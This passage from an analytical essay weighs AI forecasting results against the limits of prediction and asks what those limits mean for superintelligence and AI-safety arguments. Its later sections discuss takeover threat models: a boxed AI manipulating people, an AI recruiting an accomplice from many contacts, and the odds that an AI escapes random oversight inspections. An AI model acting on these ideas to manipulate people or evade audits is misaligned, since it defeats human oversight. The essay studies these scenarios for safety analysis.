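The Pros won every quarter, clearly in three of the four. The intervals overlap and the questions changed, so the table doesn't show that AI was falling further behind. The table also predates the systems that reached the superforecasters' level on ForecastBench. On Metaculus's continuing leaderboard, the best AI model still trailed the Pros by about 16 points in May 2026. A straight-line projection had AI models overtaking the Pros around June 2027, even without the extra software that improves the best systems.

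AI has also competed against a wider range of people in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, one system placed 33rd of 1,130 entrants. It also placed 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so it was well ahead of casual forecasters but slightly below the middle of the committed ones.

### Could the AI systems have known the answers?

Researchers often test AI on past events because the results are available immediately. But the AI system may have seen the answer in its training data, or may find it in a news article that a search engine has misdated. Telling the system to ignore the answer doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to act as if they hadn't been trained on the outcome still scored very differently from models that really hadn't been.

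Several early claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from tests of this kind. One system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better), but other researchers did not replicate the result on different questions. Another system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results, which may be enough to explain the small lead.

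ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because their questions are about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to trust ForecastBench's scores.

Live tests have a different weakness. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for its market questions, so a system can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the results as of 11 August 2026. Of the entrants with enough completed questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none beat it by a statistically significant margin after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and their similar scores on market questions may partly reflect the same market prices.

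These systems depend heavily on current information. When AIA Forecaster's developers removed its access to web search in a live test, its Brier score (lower is better) became 3.6 times as high. Searches can find both facts and other people's opinions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### How does accuracy fall with the horizon?

A hypothetical election shows why distant events are harder to predict. Suppose a candidate leads by 4 percentage points, and the lead changes randomly each week, typically by about 2 points. The typical total change grows with the square root of the number of weeks. The table shows the candidate's chance of winning and the best attainable Brier score.

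| Weeks to the election | Chance of winning | Best attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.13 |
| 16 | 69% | 0.21 |
| 52 | 61% | 0.24 |

After a year, the best score is close to 0.25, which a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Someone who knew which events would change voters' minds could do better, but each of those events would also have to be forecast.

There is little evidence about how well AI systems forecast over long horizons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The systems' parity with superforecasters may therefore not extend to events a year or more away. *LifeSentence* hints that the timing of events in individual lives is also harder to predict further ahead. When it named the next event correctly, its estimate of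 the person's age was off by 1.15 years on average. When asked when a particular future event would happen, it was off by 4.23 years. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the horizon may explain only part of the gap.

### Are people and AI converging?

On ForecastBench, the best AI systems went from clearly behind the superforecasters to roughly level with them between October 2025 and July 2026, somewhat faster than the institute had projected. Part of that gain came from adding search tools and combining several models, so the underlying models improved more slowly than the systems did.

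If people and AI were both near the best attainable score, AI's progress should slow as it reaches the superforecasters' level. It is too early to tell, because the first systems reached that level only recently. The market questions are a poor test, since entrants who start from the same market price will get similar scores even if much better forecasts are possible. AI could also fail to beat the price without being near a ceiling, because traders may already use AI, and the price would then become more accurate as the systems improve.

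The human standard can improve too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an older language model, made participants' forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 expected AI to overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028.

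The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would allow a direct comparison with AI systems to replace the one from 2024. It also planned to add questions that ask for quantiles, as the epidemic hubs do. If AI systems pass the superforecasters on the same new questions and keep improving, the superforecasters had not reached the limit of predictability.

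## What do these limits mean for claims of near-omniscient AI?

These limits rule out an AI that foresees every development in an epidemic or a society, but not one that forecasts much better than people do, or one that reaches its goals without forecasting very far ahead. The best-known writers on superintelligence have mostly claimed only these weaker abilities.

### What people have claimed

The boldest claim of near-omniscience dates from 1814, when the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it. Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such a mind, and that it would see the future as it sees the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) quotes this passage to explain why someone might expect unlimited foresight from a superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson believe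 that people often make this assumption without stating it, but they don't attribute it to anyone.

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a story about how much a mind could learn from very little data. Stars begin to flicker, sending Earth one bit (a 0 or a 1) each second. After a month and a half, people have about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture of objects in another universe. A new picture arrives every ten years. Humanity, whose average IQ in the story is 140, has worked out much of that universe's physics by the third picture.

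Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) includes the objection that Newton's theory takes far fewer symbols to write down. That is a good reason to rank general relativity below Newton's theory, but Yudkowsky's claim already allows for that ranking.

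Yudkowsky also accepts that data limit what anyone can infer. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining explanations, and it provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He uses the story to argue that people are nowhere near this limit.

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on the AI safety website Arbital, defines a more precise standard. An AI is efficient relative to people if they can't predict its errors. It needn't know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could make the same correction itself. The page also suggests imagining a goal-driven AI as a time machine that always outputs the action that best achieves its goal. Taken literally, this would require knowing the consequences of every action, but the definition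 requires much less.

The epidemic hubs' forecasts fell short of even this standard. By late 2021, anyone who had studied the COVID-19 case forecasts could have predicted that the next prediction intervals would be too narrow. An efficient forecaster would have widened them, but might still have been unable to predict when the next variant would appear.

The claim closest to near-omniscience comes from stories that people in the field tell one another. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes one in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for people to follow, that leads to tiny factories that kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson hadn't found a written example, and they note that few people's views depend on the story.

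At least one leader of an AI company has rejected the idea that AI will have unlimited foresight. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, a definition he gave in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). But he wrote in the 2024 essay that such an AI could see "only marginally further ahead" in a chaotic system than people and computers can today. He also expects missing data and slow experiments to hold it back, though less over time as it finds ways around them.

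### Why mathematics is different

In Yudkowsky's example, the same law of nature governs every frame of the apple's fall, so each frame is evidence about that law. Next winter's influenza season depends partly on mutations and decisions that haven't happened yet. If last month's hospital admissions aren't correlated with those mutations and decisions, then by Yudkowsky's rule no mind could learn about them from the admissions. A superintelligence might need very little data to work out how influenza spreads and still be unable to predict when the next peak will come. *The Structure of Opacity* (rfarell, 2025) argues more generally that a machine with the exact laws of physics would not have all their consequences.

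Mathematics has no such gap between the available information and the answer. AI settled several major open problems in 2026. For example, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This required no measurements, because the definitions of a point, a plane and a distance determine the answer, and the answer couldn't change while the AI was working.

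The best attainable Brier score for a provable statement is zero, because the available information is enough to be certain and correct. For the imaginary county where admissions had a 0.3 chance of rising, the best attainable score was 0.17 even with the wastewater test.

Feedback is also much faster in mathematics. A computer can often check a proof immediately, so an AI can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. An influenza forecaster waits a week for each result and sees one or two national peaks a winter.

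Complete information doesn't always make an answer easy to find. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can calculate it for most positions. rfarell cites a Google DeepMind model that learned to evaluate positions without searching through future moves. It played at grandmaster level but was weaker than the program used to train it, which does search future moves.

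Success in mathematics is still some evidence about forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports doubting that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge until they solved open mathematical problems. De Neufville now considers them close to the best human forecasters. This is a good reason to expect AI to make fewer reasoning errors, but it has no bearing on how many errors come from missing information.

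### Ceilings on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue that some abilities have a low ceiling, however intelligent the mind. They define superintelligence as a mind with unlimited thinking power that still obeys the laws of physics, so any limit on it also applies to weaker minds. AI Impacts compares three games. Almost everyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, so people were well below the ceiling in chess. In pinball, chaos stops any player from planning more than a few bounces ahead.

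The argument's main strength is that chaos makes some of these limits provable. Heninger and Johnson don't conclude that intelligence becomes useless, since a superintelligence could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems and might find patterns that people have missed. In some systems, though, even the statistics change unpredictably.

The argument from chaos may be weaker than it first appears, because it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, and engineers can sometimes remove or control the chaos.

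Barak and Edelman drew a stronger conclusion in 2022. They argued that long-term goals reward rules of thumb more than detailed prediction, so people assisted by specialised AI could compete with a superintelligence. Part of their evidence was that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests that leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma. Although it stresses the limits of prediction, it expects a superintelligence to have a considerable advantage and thinks people are unlikely to keep up.

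The epidemic record only partly supports the reply that most of what matters to people may not be chaotic. Chaos explains little of the error in forecasts up to four weeks ahead, so it doesn't impose a low limit on their accuracy. But those forecasts still missed surges because of late data, new variants and changes in behaviour, so a system may be hard to predict even if it isn't chaotic.

Another reply is that a mind can be far more capable than people without being close to omniscient. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagines an AI that matches 10 trillion unusually capable people, each working at 100 times human speed and with robot bodies. If this AI read only the weekly admission counts, its influenza forecasts would face the same limit on accuracy as anyone's. But it could use the robots to test everyone in the country each morning, which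 would probably improve its forecasts more than the extra thinking would.

### Are the best human forecasters near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without relying on chaos. They argue that there are few real-world tasks in which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They think most of the remaining error in forecasting is irreducible and that trained people are already close to the limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

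Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as poor calibration. Poor calibration was a major fault in the epidemic hubs, where an AI that only corrected overconfident intervals would have beaten many of the teams. Their prediction doesn't specify whether a similar advantage in geopolitical forecasting would count as meaningful.

Researchers have mistaken human failure for a limit of this kind before. Sotala (2016) recounts in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* how the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was impossible. Tetlock's next project identified superforecasters, whose forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate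 than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Kahneman and Klein may still be right about events many years away, but there was much more room for skill over shorter periods than Tetlock's first study had suggested.

Tripling the horizon like this would be very hard in a chaotic system. If a forecast stays useful until its error has grown 1,000-fold, making it last three times as long requires initial measurements that are a million times more precise. The superforecasters had no such advantage in data, so chaos probably wasn't what limited the other participants' forecasts.

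The latest results don't settle whether people are near the limit. In summer 2026, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking, but their lead over the AI team had been 20 points a year earlier.

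*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) claims that such results are already falsifying Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But its evidence is that AI was catching up with superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute considers its results more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect parity if people are near the limit. A clear and lasting lead over well-equipped human teams would show that their prediction was wrong.

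An AI might benefit from even a small forecasting lead. Suppose a market puts the chance of each of 1,000 unrelated events at 50%, and an AI correctly puts it at 53%. The AI's expected Brier score is 0.2491 and the market's is 0.25, a difference that almost no test would detect. If the AI bets $1 on each event at even odds, it makes about $60 on average and has about a 97% chance of finishing ahead.

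Some reported gains are much larger. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the story, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to share their results. Dominus found no entrant on ForecastBench that had reliably beaten the market prices it received.

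A small advantage is worth less when decisions are rare or share the same risks. If the 1,000 bets all depended on one election, the AI would have a 53% chance of winning them all and would otherwise lose them all. Epidemics are closer to this case than to independent bets, because one new variant can ruin the forecasts for every state at once. An AI with slightly better epidemic forecasts could save hospitals money over many ordinary weeks and still leave them unprepared for the next surge.

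### Control instead of prediction

A capable agent can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable details, much as good pinball players aim for the ramps. In the LessWrong comments, one reader argues that intelligence is mainly about pushing the world towards intended outcomes rather than predicting it from a distance.

Suppose 100 people have caught a new virus, and nobody knows whether each will infect 1.5 or 3 others on average. Officials can prevent 75% of transmission by vaccinating people and isolating patients.

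| | R = 1.5 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| New infections in the fifth round, without measures | 759 | 24,300 |
| R with measures | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Average total infections, with measures | 160 | 400 |

Without the measures, the two possible values of R lead to outcomes that differ by a factor of 32, so a hospital badly needs to know which is right. If the measures are in place, a hospital that can handle 500 infections will probably cope whichever value is right. Chance differences in who infects whom would typically change the larger total by about 90.

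The measures work whenever they prevent a share of transmission greater than

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

To stop an epidemic from growing, measures must prevent 33% of transmission if R, the average number of people each case infects, is 1.5, and 67% if R is 3. Officials who don't know R can aim for 67%, though this may mean stricter measures than they need.

Better forecasts would reduce that burden, and controlling an epidemic also requires some prediction. In the model of Spain's first lockdown, a small difference in how many people left confinement each day determined whether the epidemic peaked or kept growing. Officials who impose a lockdown therefore have to predict how well people will comply. They may also have no vaccine when the first cases appear, and a new variant can push R back above 1. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had considerable power to reduce transmission but still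 faced repeated waves.

Control works best with frequent feedback. Suppose errors in a chaotic system double every day and a controller can measure and correct them to within 1 millimetre. With daily corrections, the error never exceeds 2 millimetres, but after ten days without correction it reaches about a metre. AI Impacts makes the same point about weather, which people can partly influence by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their efforts every day.

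One LessWrong commenter calls chaotic systems "steerable" because a tiny push can eventually have a large effect. But choosing the right push in advance requires knowledge that chaos makes hard to get. Another commenter adds that other people can push back, and need much less intelligence to do so if they can respond faster.

Feedback also makes long plans much more likely to succeed. The next table shows the chance of completing a 20-step plan, assuming attempts are independent and failures do no harm.

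| Chance that one attempt at a step works | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 15% | 58% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 98% |

The first column describes an AI that had to set off the whole chain with a single remark. Its real chances would be worse than the column shows, since nobody can predict 20 successive human reactions with 90% confidence. An AI that could watch the results and try again would need far less foresight. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the humans who outwit their slow-thinking creators first study them in conversation and then act in stages.

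### Safety arguments that need foresight

The limits on prediction defeat any argument for AI danger that assumes an AI could plan a long chain of human reactions from inside a box, but few serious arguments seem to need that assumption. In the comments on the Arbital page, one reader says they have seen very few arguments that rely even on efficiency, and the person replying concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. Most arguments for AI danger would still work if the AI only planned better than people and adapted faster when its plans failed.

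Limits on prediction are also a poor basis for reassurance. Heninger and Johnson suggest that people may be harder to manipulate if chaos in the brain makes some of their behaviour unpredictable. According to AI Impacts, small errors in a simulation of chaotic neurons typically grow out of control in less than a second. But people manipulate others by using appeals that often work, without simulating anyone's neurons, and an AI could learn which appeals work on whom.

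An AI may also not need to persuade any particular person. Suppose it needs one accomplice and can contact 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is above 99.99%, although the AI can't predict who it will be. Individual luck matters less among so many people, as it does in a large epidemic. The unpredictability of brains would therefore protect a particular official or engineer better than it would protect the public as a whole.

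Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. In reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in one-to-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, so the experiment tests a weaker ability than the one Narayanan and Kapoor meant.

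If an AI can make up for limited foresight by controlling events, safety depends heavily on what it can observe and do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend restricting the power that AI systems acquire, through measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. Someone who expects superintelligence can support these measures too. An AI that can't see the results of its actions or try again belongs in the first column of the table.

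Overseers can also make their inspections unpredictable. Suppose they inspect a random 5% of an AI's actions, and the AI can neither predict nor influence which ones are chosen. If the AI breaks a rule 50 times, there is about an 8% chance that none of the violations will be inspected. This works only if the inspectors can recognise a violation, which may be difficult if the AI is much more intelligent than they are.

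### Trusting and testing long-range advice

A superintelligence could be an excellent adviser and still give wide ranges for distant events. If people could not predict its errors, replacing its wide range with a confident human guess would usually make the forecast worse. A government would do better to choose a plan that works across most of the range, as in the vaccination example.

An AI's high confidence about a distant event needs an explanation. The prediction might depend on something stable, such as the number of 70-year-olds in 2040, all of whom have already been born. Or the AI might be able to cause the event, perhaps just by announcing it. Otherwise the user should suspect overconfidence, which was common even in epidemic forecasts for the following week.

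Good advice also depends on conditional forecasts, one for each possible choice. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. One of the main open questions, in Alexander's view, is how well that success carries over to conditional questions.

Accurate conditional forecasts can lead to bad advice. Suppose severe and mild waves are equally likely, and the government usually imposes a lockdown only when a wave looks severe.

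| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions without a lockdown | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Hospital admissions with a lockdown | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of a lockdown | 90% | 10% |

A lockdown reduces admissions by 40% in both severe and mild waves. But lockdowns mostly happen in severe waves, so the correct forecast is 11,100 admissions if there is a lockdown and 6,500 if there isn't. An AI that gave these two numbers would score well for accuracy, but a minister who used them to decide whether to impose a lockdown would wrongly conclude that lockdowns increase admissions.

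To test an AI's advice, researchers need to know what a choice causes. For example, if a lottery decided which of 200 similar counties got a mobile vaccination clinic first, researchers could ask the AI to forecast the clinics' effect, then score the forecast by comparing the counties that had clinics with those still waiting. Governments can't decide national lockdowns by lottery, so the AI's advice on the largest decisions would remain the hardest to check.

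Tests should use events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench does, and report scores separately for each forecast horizon. Suppose an AI claims to be 99% sure of each of 100 unrelated forecasts. If that confidence is justified, the AI has only a 2% chance of being wrong four or more times. If it is right 95% of the time, that chance is 74%. A test of this size could therefore expose the overconfidence within weeks if the forecasts looked one week ahead, but it would take ten years if they looked ten years ahead.

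Researchers can get some early evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasters by also asking them about nearer events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers to humanity, including pandemics and AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The scores therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's view of the distant future.

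An AI adviser could make similar short-term forecasts with each long-range recommendation. If it recommends a vaccine programme because of what it expects in 2040, it could also predict next year's uptake, infections and side effects. Large errors in those forecasts would be a good reason to reconsider the programme. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence for the programme than large errors would be against it, since the AI could be right about next year and wrong about 2040.
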